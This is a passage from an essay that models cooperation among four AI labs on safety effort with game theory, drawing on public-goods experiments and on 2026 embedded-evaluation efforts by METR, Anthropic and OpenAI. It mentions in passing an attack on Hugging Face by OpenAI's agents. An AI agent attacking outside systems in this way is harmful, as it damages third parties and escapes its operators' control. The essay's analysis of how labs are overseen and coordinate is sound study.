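Suppose safety effort achieves nothing unless all four labs give their 20 units. A lab that contributes gets 32 units if the other three also contribute and zero if they don't, while a lab that keeps its units has 20 whatever the others do. Even in a single round, a lab can expect more from contributing if it thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that all three rivals will contribute.

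A conditional cooperator's contribution changes more gradually with its beliefs. Under the average rule that Fischbacher and Gächter found in Zurich, a lab that expects 12 units from each rival gives about 6.1 units. If it correctly expected 18, it would give 8.6.

### How confident a lab has to be

In the repeated game, a small error can make the difference between full cooperation and none. Suppose each of a lab's three rivals independently follows grim trigger with probability *q*, and otherwise never contributes. A lab that contributes in the first round gives up 12 units, whatever its rivals turn out to be. If all three follow grim trigger, which has probability *q*³, the lab gains 12 units in every later round, and those rounds together count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the first. If even one rival contributes nothing, cooperation collapses and there are no later gains. Contributing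 therefore pays when

*q*³ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

| Continuation weight (δ) | Chance needed that all three rivals cooperate | Chance needed for each rival (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.72 | 39% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 48% |

Now suppose that δ is 0.8 and that each lab is 90% likely to be willing to follow grim trigger, but its rivals believe the chance is 60%. With correct beliefs, a willing lab would expect 12 × 0.729 × 4 = 35 units of later gains in return for 12 units now. At 60%, it expects only 12 × 0.216 × 4 = 10.4, so it contributes nothing. The other labs reason the same way. There is a 66% chance that all four are willing, in which case each ends up with a total of 100 units when it could have had 160. If they had estimated each other's chance of being willing at 63% instead of 60%, the willing labs would have contributed.

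The labs' experience won't correct this mistake, because each sees three rivals contributing nothing, just as it feared. Torges describes a similar problem in bargaining between AI systems in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. Two parties can start from different but reasonable assumptions, so that one thinks its threat is credible while the other thinks the threat is a bluff. Such differences can persist because the parties' behaviour fits more than one explanation.

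Misjudging how much rivals trust each other is enough to cause the same failure, even if all four labs are willing to contribute and each knows that the others are. A willing lab contributes only if it is confident enough that its rivals will too. If each lab thinks there is a 40% chance that any given rival is too pessimistic to contribute, it puts the chance of that rival contributing at 60%, which is too low, so again nobody contributes.

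The formula is too strict if the labs' willingness to cooperate has a common cause. If that cause would make either all three rivals willing or none of them, the chance that all three cooperate is *q* instead of *q*³, and at δ = 0.8 a lab needs only 25% confidence. A frightening accident could have this effect. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "had happened to them". A lab that expects its rivals to react this way has more reason to slow down too.

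### How far people misread each other

Business leaders make these errors too. In *Do You Know that I Know that You Know…?*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2021) asked managers of firms in New Zealand what inflation they expected and what they thought other managers expected. They then gave some managers new information and asked again. Managers who expected high inflation tended to think that others did too. Level-k reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead, did little to explain the answers. A model in which managers start with different long-run views explained them better, which fits Torges's argument about differing assumptions.

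Lab leaders may well be worse at guessing each other's plans than these managers were at guessing each other's inflation forecasts, because lab leaders have reasons to hide their plans and the managers had no reason to hide their forecasts.

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) combines field studies of people's mistaken beliefs about others and finds such errors in many areas of life. The errors tend to lean in one direction, so they don't average out across people. People also judge their own group more accurately than other groups, and their guesses about others tend to resemble their own attitudes. If the same is true of AI companies, a lab keen to race will overestimate how keen its rivals are, while a lab that wants to slow down will be more trusting. That trust helps cooperation only if every lab shares it.

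The best evidence about a shared danger comes from climate change. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but on average people thought that only 43% of their compatriots would. The four-lab game requires 63% at δ = 0.8, so labs would start cooperating if they believed the figure was 69%, but not if they believed it was 43%. Saying yes in a survey is easier than paying, so the true willingness may be lower than 69%.

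Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can change what they do. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott studied about 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia. The great majority privately supported women working outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true level of support in their group. Of the informed men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. The share of wives who had an outside job differed little between the two.

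Bursztyn and Yang conclude that corrections usually change beliefs but only sometimes change behaviour, and often only soon after people receive the information.

Learning that others will contribute more than expected can even make people contribute less. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told some university students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students planned to attend a pro-democracy march the next day. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, presumably because they felt less needed. Similarly, a lab that learns its rivals are careful might decide that the industry is already safe enough.

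It's hard to tell whether AI labs misread each other this badly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement in July that the industry might soon need to slow down, along with a conviction that no lab could risk doing so alone. The labs may have been too pessimistic about each other, or they may have been right. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement published that week, gave them some evidence, but 267 of its first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Rivals can count an anonymous signature, but they can't learn from it who at the company wants to slow down or whether that person has any say in the decision.

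A survey like the climate one would cost very little. A third party trusted by all the labs could ask each lab's leaders in confidence whether they would slow down if the others did, and how many of the others they think would say yes. Publishing only the totals would reveal any gap between the leaders' actual willingness and what their rivals expect, without exposing anyone's answers.

### The missile gap

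In the late 1950s, the United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union was building. After the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence projected that they could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes soon after he took office.

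The missile gap in fact favoured the United States. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was probably too high. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The misreading therefore explains why the build-up sped up better than why it grew so large, since domestic politics and competition between the armed services also played a part.

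An AI lab could easily make a similar mistake. It can't see a rival's training runs, and the rival may exaggerate its progress to impress investors and recruits, as Khrushchev did to impress Washington.

### What embedded evaluators can reveal

Embedded evaluators could help labs correct mistaken beliefs about their rivals, as the satellites did for Washington. Amodei calls them "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to limit the pace of development. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees.

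This kind of access is best at correcting mistaken beliefs about what a lab has done. An evaluator can check whether a lab ran the tests it promised, or whether its researchers used a new model during a waiting period, but only if the lab's promise was precise enough to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' current safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She thinks outside investigators should for now concentrate on producing evidence about the risks and how companies manage them.

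Evaluators can also learn something about intentions. If they follow a lab's decisions for months, they will notice whether the safety team loses every argument. But a chief executive can change the lab's plans the week after a report comes out, and evaluators can't report on a project nobody tells them about. A team inside one lab also can't tell that lab what its rivals believe, though if a report is public, the lab at least knows its rivals have had the chance to read it.

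Suppose, as before, that δ is 0.8 and each lab thinks its rivals are 60% likely to be willing, just short of the 63% it needs. An evaluator then reports that a rival has kept a commitment. If willing labs always keep it and unwilling ones keep it half the time, the estimate for that rival rises to

0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

Reports like this on all three rivals would be more than enough to start cooperation. But if the commitment is so easy to keep that unwilling labs keep it 90% of the time, the estimate rises only to 62.5%, and the labs still don't cooperate. A clean report on a 14-day wait may be similarly weak evidence, because almost any lab could put up with 14 days.

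The evaluators would also have to do much better if the labs cared less about the future. At δ = 0.6, a clean report on each rival would be enough only if unwilling labs broke the commitment at least 78% of the time.

### What the evaluators have done so far

The most detailed example is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the study, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

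METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR was able to read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it wasn't false. Anthropic's conditional commitments refer to models that have helped double the pace of AI progress, so a rival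 trying to work out whether those commitments apply would want to know how close Anthropic thinks it is to doubling.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) said that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. In it, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

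These disagreements make METR's favourable findings more believable. Gyges is not persuaded and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if it had to be as independent as an accountant. The redactions in METR's report also create a problem of higher-order beliefs, because a lab may trust the verdict completely without knowing whether its rivals do.

OpenAI started later. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a pilot in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These subjects don't include the pace of development, which a rival thinking of slowing down would most want to know about.

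Altman had promised evaluators much the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and approves of all four groups, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, though it may satisfy the vaguer White House Accord. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Rivals can't tell from the pilot alone whether OpenAI is moving carefully because outsiders with full access are a security risk, or has changed its mind about the promise.

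The other signatories of the Accord have made less visible progress so far. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that all six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Nobody has yet settled what auditors should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on building the field over five years.

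METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator with access to several labs can judge them all by the same standard, which the labs can't do for each other. If the evaluator reported on all the labs at once, each lab would also know that its rivals had seen the same results.

### When transparency hurts

Correcting a lab's mistaken belief about a rival helps cooperation only if the rival is more willing to cooperate than the lab thought. Suppose each lab is 50% likely to be willing to cooperate, but its rivals think the figure is 80%. At δ = 0.8, every willing lab contributes in the first round. If an evaluator published the true figure beforehand, none of them would contribute, because 0.5³ × 4 is only 0.5.

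A willing lab would be better off knowing, because by contributing it would have given up 12 units and gained 6 on average. But the four labs as a group would be worse off in that round, because every 20 units that a lab gives by mistake are worth 32 to them together. People outside the labs would also lose the benefit of that safety effort. Among conditional cooperators, an evaluator who exposes one cheat can lower everyone's contributions, including those of labs that would have kept contributing if they hadn't known about it.

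Finding out that a rival is ahead can be just as harmful. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the risk of disaster was higher when the four hostile teams knew each other's capabilities. The end of the missile gap also shows how a rival may react. In October 1961 the American government announced publicly that its nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness Washington had exposed.

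METR's report could have a similar effect. If a rival reads that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, it might decide that slowing down is too risky. It could also copy whatever it learned about the methods behind the acceleration. Anthropic gave this danger as its reason for the redactions.

Evaluators could avoid some of this by reporting on compliance separately from capability. A lab deciding whether to keep its side of a bargain needs to know whether its rivals are keeping theirs, but not how fast their models are improving. The public has a good claim to both kinds of information, since it bears the risk. But an evaluator could give a yes or no answer on whether Anthropic observed its 14-day wait, and no rival could use that answer to build a better model.

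## Error, limited reasoning and unknown danger thresholds

A lab can know exactly what its rivals believe and still make a bad decision. Its chief executive may misjudge a trade-off, or a team may release a model before a test has finished. Economic models of such errors, and of people who think only a few steps ahead, are precise enough to apply to the four-lab game.

### Costly mistakes and cheap ones

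People are less likely to make a mistake when they would lose more from it. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined an equilibrium based on this idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones and correctly predict how often others will make mistakes.

The most common version uses the logit formula. If one of two options pays *x* more than the other on average, a player chooses it with probability

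1/(1 + e^(−λ*x*))

where λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player might as well flip a coin. As λ grows, mistakes disappear and the players end up at a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the four-lab game lasts one round and each lab must give all 20 units or nothing. Giving leaves a lab 12 units worse off whatever its rivals do, so it gives with probability 1/(1 + e^(12λ)).

| Precision (λ) | Chance of contributing |
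|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |

At λ = 0.1, each lab gives 4.6 units on average. If labs could give any amount between 0 and 20, the average would rise to about 8, because a lab loses so little by giving one or two units by mistake.

A theory with an adjustable error rate can become too flexible. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour if the errors can take any form. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that researchers almost always assume errors of the same kind for every option, and that the theory then predicts nobody will choose the worse of two options more than half the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas that Gächter and colleagues ran, cooperation ranged from 28% to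 64%. Errors of this kind could explain a rate of 28% but not 64%.

### How much of the giving is error?

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, calculated how much players would contribute through error alone when they can give any amount. Average contributions would lie between zero and half of what players have, and would rise with the return on each unit because giving by mistake would cost less. Both patterns are common in experiments.

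The theory can also explain some of the decline in contributions over time. Players start out giving about half of what they have, then drift towards whatever pays better, making random errors as they do. Contributions fall until they reach the equilibrium, which is still above zero. However, this wouldn't explain why contributions jump back up when a game restarts.

Error alone also can't explain the effect of group size. In the experiments that Anderson and colleagues analysed, where each unit contributed returned 0.3 to every player, average contributions were 6% in groups of four, 23% in groups of ten and 58% in groups of forty. Giving a unit cost the player 0.7 in every group, so mistakes should have been equally common. But an altruist's contribution benefits more people in a larger group. Anderson and colleagues estimated that players valued a dollar for someone else as much as 6.7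 cents for themselves. In a group of forty, the gains to the 39 other players were therefore worth 39 × 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.78 to the giver, slightly more than the 0.7 it cost, so average contributions could exceed 50%.

This estimate depends on the low return. When Anderson and colleagues looked only at games with a return of 0.75, they found no sign of altruism. But other experiments also point to a mixture of error and altruism. In *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) attribute the extra giving to random variation and a few altruists. In *Altruism and Noisy Behavior in One-Shot Public Goods Experiments*, Goeree, Holt and Laury varied a contribution's return to others separately from its return to the giver. People generally gave more when others gained more, which a careless but selfish player would have no reason to do.

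Altruism this weak would have little effect on four labs, raising the chance that a lab contributes from 23% to 26% at λ = 0.1. Neither error nor altruism explains why most people match what others give, since a player influenced only by error and altruism would have entered about the same number in every row of the Zurich table.

To the extent that error explains contributions, better decisions would reduce them. A lab that hired enough analysts to raise its λ from 0.1 to 0.2 would become about a third as likely to contribute.

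### How error breaks an agreement

In a repeated game, by contrast, error destroys cooperation. If each of four labs fails to contribute by mistake in 5% of rounds, all four contribute in only 81% of rounds. Under grim trigger, cooperation therefore ends after about five rounds on average.

At δ = 0.8, grim trigger is worth 60 units more to each lab than never cooperating if there are no errors, but only 33 more with these errors. Cooperation now has only an 81% chance of lasting from one round to the next, so the labs must also be more patient to sustain it. The lowest δ that works rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.81, or about 0.61.

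The labs would do better to suspend contributions for a while after a failure and then start again. At δ = 0.8, a suspension of two rounds is slightly too short to deter a lab from cheating on purpose, but three rounds is enough. With a three-round suspension, the agreement is worth 42 units to each lab, which recovers about a third of the value lost to error.

The 5% error rate is an assumption. In a quantal response equilibrium, a lab's error rate depends on how much it would lose by defecting, which depends on how often its rivals err. Suppose λ is 0.1, δ is 0.8 and the labs follow grim trigger. A lab that expects no errors from its rivals would lose 36 units by defecting, so it errs in 2.7% of rounds. If all four labs err that often, the agreement probably won't last long, so each would lose only 19 units by defecting and errs in 13% of rounds. At that error rate, a lab gains by defecting,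 so the agreement collapses and each lab contributes 23% of the time, as it would in a single round.

At λ = 0.2, the same agreement can last, with each lab erring in fewer than one round in a thousand. More careful decisions sustain this agreement, although they reduced giving in the one-round game. Nobody has measured λ for an AI lab, so it's hard to tell whether real labs decide carefully enough for the agreement to last.

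### What people do when partners slip

People tolerate more defection than the grim trigger strategy allows. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in most of which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Players knew how often this happened, but they couldn't tell whether a partner had defected deliberately. After each round, there was a seven-in-eight chance of another. The table gives the results for the version most favourable to cooperation, in which a player gave up 2 points to give the partner 8.

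| | No errors | Errors 1 time in 16 | Errors 1 time in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to cooperate | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Leniency: cooperated again after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Forgiveness: returned to cooperating after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share of players using grim trigger | 15% | 3% | 4% |

An error rate of one in sixteen, slightly higher than the 5% in the example above, did not visibly reduce cooperation. Many players wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Cooperation fell when the error rate was one in eight, and an estimated 23% of players always defected at that rate. The main finding seems solid, since FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful replication in 2016.

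People were patient, but the payoffs still affected how often they cooperated. When errors occurred one time in eight, people cooperated 32% of the time if the payoffs were too poor for any cooperative equilibrium to exist, and between 49% and 61% of the time if one did exist.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is forgiving but not lenient, and it handles errors badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another error interrupts them. Players who retaliate only after two defections in a row avoid this, but someone who defects every other round can exploit them, as Fudenberg and colleagues confirmed by simulation. If three labs in the four-lab game were this lenient, the fourth could contribute in alternate rounds and earn 38 on average, while the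 others earned 28 each.

Leniency would be less risky if labs could tell accidents from cheating. The players in the experiment couldn't, but an embedded evaluator might be able to report that a lab missed a test because its equipment failed. The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, because both players always saw the same moves, whereas one lab may think it has seen a breach that the others haven't noticed.

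### Thinking a few steps ahead

Players in a quantal response equilibrium make mistakes, but on average they predict their rivals correctly. Other models, such as level-k reasoning, drop the assumption of correct prediction. A level-0 player follows a simple habit and ignores everyone else. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

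Suppose each lab wants to release its next model one month before its earliest rival, and a level-0 lab always tests for six months. A level-1 lab then tests for five months, a level-2 lab for four and a level-3 lab for three. In the Nash equilibrium, no lab tests at all. Limited reasoning therefore preserves some testing in this example, although labs above level 0 misjudge their rivals unless those rivals are all exactly one level below them.

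Limited reasoning may also help sustain cooperation when players know which round is the last. Cooperation unravels from the last round to the first only if players reason all the way back and expect their rivals to do the same. The centipede game tests this by having two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take the larger share of a growing sum. By that reasoning, the first player should end the game immediately, but fewer than 10% do, as Goeree and colleagues recount in their primer. People stopped earlier when thousands of dollars were at stake, but most still didn't stop at once. Labs might likewise keep cooperating for a while even if they knew when the race would end.

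In a cognitive hierarchy, players also think a limited number of steps ahead, but they expect to face a mixture of all the lower types, not just the type one step below their own. *Who thinks about the competition?* (Goldfarb and Xiao, 2010) uses this model to estimate how far ahead real managers think. A 1996 law had opened local telephone service in the United States to competition, and new companies had to choose which cities to enter without knowing where their rivals would go. Many ended up in the same places and lost money.

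Goldfarb and Xiao used the markets that 96 companies entered in 1998 to estimate how many steps ahead their managers were thinking. They estimated that 7.5% of companies ignored their rivals, 19.4% thought one step ahead, 25.2% thought two steps ahead and 12.1% thought at least five. The average was 2.6 steps. Managers with more experience or with degrees in economics or business tended to think further ahead, and companies whose managers did so were more likely to survive. By 2002, after many of the companies had failed, the average was 4.35, although by then companies could also see which markets their rivals had entered.

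The estimates rest on the strong assumption that experience and education helped managers predict the competition but not run their companies better in other ways. Goldfarb and Xiao also can't rule out that experienced managers simply had better inside information. Leaders of frontier labs have watched the same few rivals for years, so they probably resemble the survivors of 2002 more than the newcomers of 1998. But if four labs had leaders like those of 1998, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of the four thought no more than one step ahead.

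To see how the cognitive hierarchy differs from level-k reasoning, suppose that an expensive test for some shared danger would protect all four labs, and that only one lab needs to run it. A lab that ignores its rivals runs the test because the result is worth the money. A lab that thinks one step ahead expects all its rivals to run the test, so it doesn't. Under level-k reasoning, a lab that thinks two steps ahead expects all its rivals to skip the test for that reason, so it runs the test itself. In a cognitive hierarchy, the same lab allows for rivals of both types. With the proportions of each type that Goldfarb and Xiao estimated, it puts the chance that at least one rival will run the test at 62%. It might well decide not to run the test either, and the labs could all end up without it.

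In a cursed equilibrium, players know how often their rivals take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the rivals privately know, so they infer too little from what others do. The name comes from the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction pays too much because it didn't consider why everyone else had bid less.

A lab could make this mistake when it decides whether to release a model. Suppose four labs are considering the same new training technique, which has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Each lab runs its own test, which catches a dangerous technique 60% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. A lab whose test finds nothing can put the chance of danger at 10%. Suppose it then sees all three rivals hold back, which they do only when their own tests raise an alarm. The chance of danger is now 96%, but a fully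 cursed lab draws no inference from their restraint, so it still believes the chance is 10% and goes ahead. Labs could prevent this by sharing their test results, so that nobody has to infer them.

### A danger threshold that everyone knows

In the basic four-lab game, every unit of safety effort does the same amount of good. Now suppose that safety effort is useless until the labs have contributed 40 units in total. If they contribute less, there is a 90% chance that all four lose everything they have left. Otherwise, each lab keeps what it didn't contribute.

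The obvious arrangement is for each lab to give 10. If the other three do so, a lab that gives its share keeps 10, while a lab that gives nothing keeps 20 with a probability of only 10%, which is worth 2. If the others don't give their shares, a lab that gives 10 has wasted them and can expect to keep 1. With *q* as the chance that the other three all give 10, a lab should give when

10*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) ≥ 2

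which means *q* ≥ 1/9. Repeated play with δ = 0.8 required 25% confidence, so fear of a known threshold makes cooperation much easier to start. Even limited reasoning is enough here. A lab that thinks each of its rivals is flipping a coin puts the chance that all three give at one in eight, so it gives its share, and a lab that expects rivals to think like that gives too.

The result depends on how likely the labs think the disaster is. If missing the threshold brings disaster with probability *r*, a lab does better to give only if *q*, its confidence that the others will give, is at least (1 − *r*)/*r*. This is the formula for grim trigger with *r* in place of δ. At *r* = 0.6, the lab needs to be 67% confident. Below *r* = 0.5, it does better to keep its units and risk disaster, even if it's certain that the others will give.

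In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students in groups of six €40 each, and each group needed to put a total of €120 into a climate fund over ten rounds. When missing the target meant a 90% chance of losing their remaining money, half the groups reached it and most of the rest came close. When the chance of loss was 50% or 10%, groups generally failed. The students couldn't talk to each other. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later version in which players could announce targets and pledges twice, and nine groups out of ten reached the target.

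Error is still dangerous near a threshold. If each lab has a 5% chance of failing to give its 10 units, the group has a 19% chance of falling short and a 17% chance of disaster. The labs could guard against this by agreeing to give 14 each, since any three would then give 42 and one slip would do no harm. But this brings back free riding, because a lab that expects the other three to give 14 can give nothing and keep 20 units instead of 6. The threshold gives selfish labs a reason to contribute only if each believes that the group will fail without its contribution.

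### A threshold that nobody knows

Suppose the labs know that a threshold exists but think it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 80 units. If each has given 10 units, there is a 50% chance that they have given enough. If they haven't, they still have a 10% chance of escaping disaster, so each lab has a 55% chance overall of keeping its remaining 10 units.

A lab that gives one more unit loses an expected 0.55 units, because it would have kept that unit with a probability of 55%. The extra unit raises the chance of passing the threshold by 1/80, and passing it removes a 90% chance of losing 10 units, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 10/80 = 0.11 units. Each lab would therefore rather give less. Uncertainty has turned the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish labs give about 9 units in total, although the four would do best as a group by giving about 36.

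Experiments show that a little uncertainty about a threshold can keep groups from avoiding a disaster. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg had groups of ten contribute poker chips towards a threshold they had to reach to avoid disaster. When they knew the threshold was 150 chips, 80% of groups succeeded. That fell to 40% when it could be anywhere from 145 to 155, and to none when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160. Barrett and Dannenberg had reported in 2012 that uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do hardly mattered, as long as people knew where the threshold was.

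Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a late warning could help a group succeed if it had started out uncertain about the threshold. Their 240 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay within a narrower range.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
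| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, later narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, later narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could still be due to chance. Even after this warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132, or $22 per member, that would have made them completely safe.

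When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, theory predicts that selfish players would give about $11 in total. These groups gave $101, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group. They still cooperated somewhat less than with a known threshold, and falling slightly short of a threshold can have the same result as giving nothing.

### Which case does AI risk resemble?

Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) show in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* that, in games of this type, the feasibility of cooperation depends heavily on how risk falls as people contribute more. This pattern probably differs between AI risks. Better filters stop some misuse and better security stops some thefts, so each unit of effort reduces these harms a bit, as in the basic four-lab game. The risk of losing control of a very capable model is more likely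 to have a threshold, because safeguards that almost contain such a model may be little better than no safeguards.

Nobody knows where that threshold is. METR and Anthropic couldn't even agree on whether the July models had crossed an early-warning line that Anthropic had set for itself. For the worst risks, the labs seem to be in the unknown-threshold game, with a much wider range of possible thresholds than those with which Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed. On this evidence, research that narrowed the range slightly wouldn't do much for cooperation, though it would be valuable for other reasons.

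An important difference between the climate games and AI development is that the games add everyone's contributions together, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. If one careless lab can cause a catastrophe by itself, three careful labs can't compensate for it, and safety depends on the effort of the least careful lab. One advantage is that no lab can then count on the others to cover for it, though each can still hope that its own safeguards are good enough. The effort needed also rises as models become more capable, so a lab that was safe last year may not be safe now.

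Labs could try to replace the unknown threshold with an agreed one. Governments did this when they chose 2°C as the limit for global warming. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists had not identified 2°C as the point where danger begins. The common capability limits that Pachocki proposed would be similar. Splitting the task into stages, as he suggests, may help a little, because Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an intermediate target modestly improved groups' chances of meeting the final one.

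However, the known threshold worked in the experiments because missing it led to an immediate loss that was certain or at least very likely. A lab that crosses an agreed capability limit may suffer no loss. To recreate the incentive, someone would have to attach a penalty to the limit, such as a legal ban on further training until the lab's safeguards catch up. The labs would then all know the limit and have a good reason to respect it. But they would still have had to guess where to set it, and if they guessed too high, the disaster could happen even if all four stayed within the limit.

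## Punishing labs that cut corners

A government could penalize a lab for crossing an agreed capability limit. The lab's rivals could also do so, if they were willing to accept lower payoffs themselves in order to reduce the lab's, which economists call costly punishment.

With costly punishment, labs pay to reduce a defector's earnings, whereas under grim trigger they withdraw their own cooperation. Suppose three labs give 20 units each and the fourth gives nothing, so that the three earn 24 each and the free rider earns 44. The three could take 12 units from the free rider by cutting their own contributions to 10 each. They would then earn 22 each, or 6 units less in total, and everyone would lose the benefit of 30 units of safety effort. If they could instead pay one unit to take three from the free rider, taking 12 would cost them 4 units in total and their safety effort would continue.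 *When Punishment Pays* explains that players in a large group can't withdraw cooperation from one defector without further damaging the group's cooperation, but they can punish that defector individually.

Punishment by rival labs also differs from a state penalty. A government isn't competing with the labs, and it can force a lab to pay. Rivals who punish a lab use their own resources, and nothing obliges any of them to do it.

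In a single round, a selfish lab would never punish, because punishing has a cost and no return, but in a repeated game it might. If the free rider responds to the fine by giving 20 units from then on, each rival gains 8 units a round, so a lab that paid all 4 units itself would recover them in the next round as long as δ is at least 0.5. It would do better still if another lab paid. Players who contribute but leave the punishing to others are called second-order free riders.

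### What happens when people can punish

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested this on 112 students in Zurich, using the payoffs of the four-lab game. Everybody played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. After each round with punishment, the students saw what the others in their group had given and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Every point removed 10% of what the target had earned in that round. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more, bringing the total for all ten to 30 tokens. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new group every round.

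| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Selfish players should have given nothing in all of these conditions. The students evidently disliked being taken advantage of so much that they paid to punish free riders, even those they were unlikely to meet again.

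The students also punished more than they needed to. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. At that rate, a lone free rider in the four-lab game would lose about 30 of its 44 units, though it gained only 12 by free riding. When students in the fixed groups gave less than 20 tokens and were punished, they gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average. A lab that wrongly expected its rivals to tolerate free riding could therefore learn otherwise in a single round, but punishment doesn't correct labs that are too pessimistic about their rivals.

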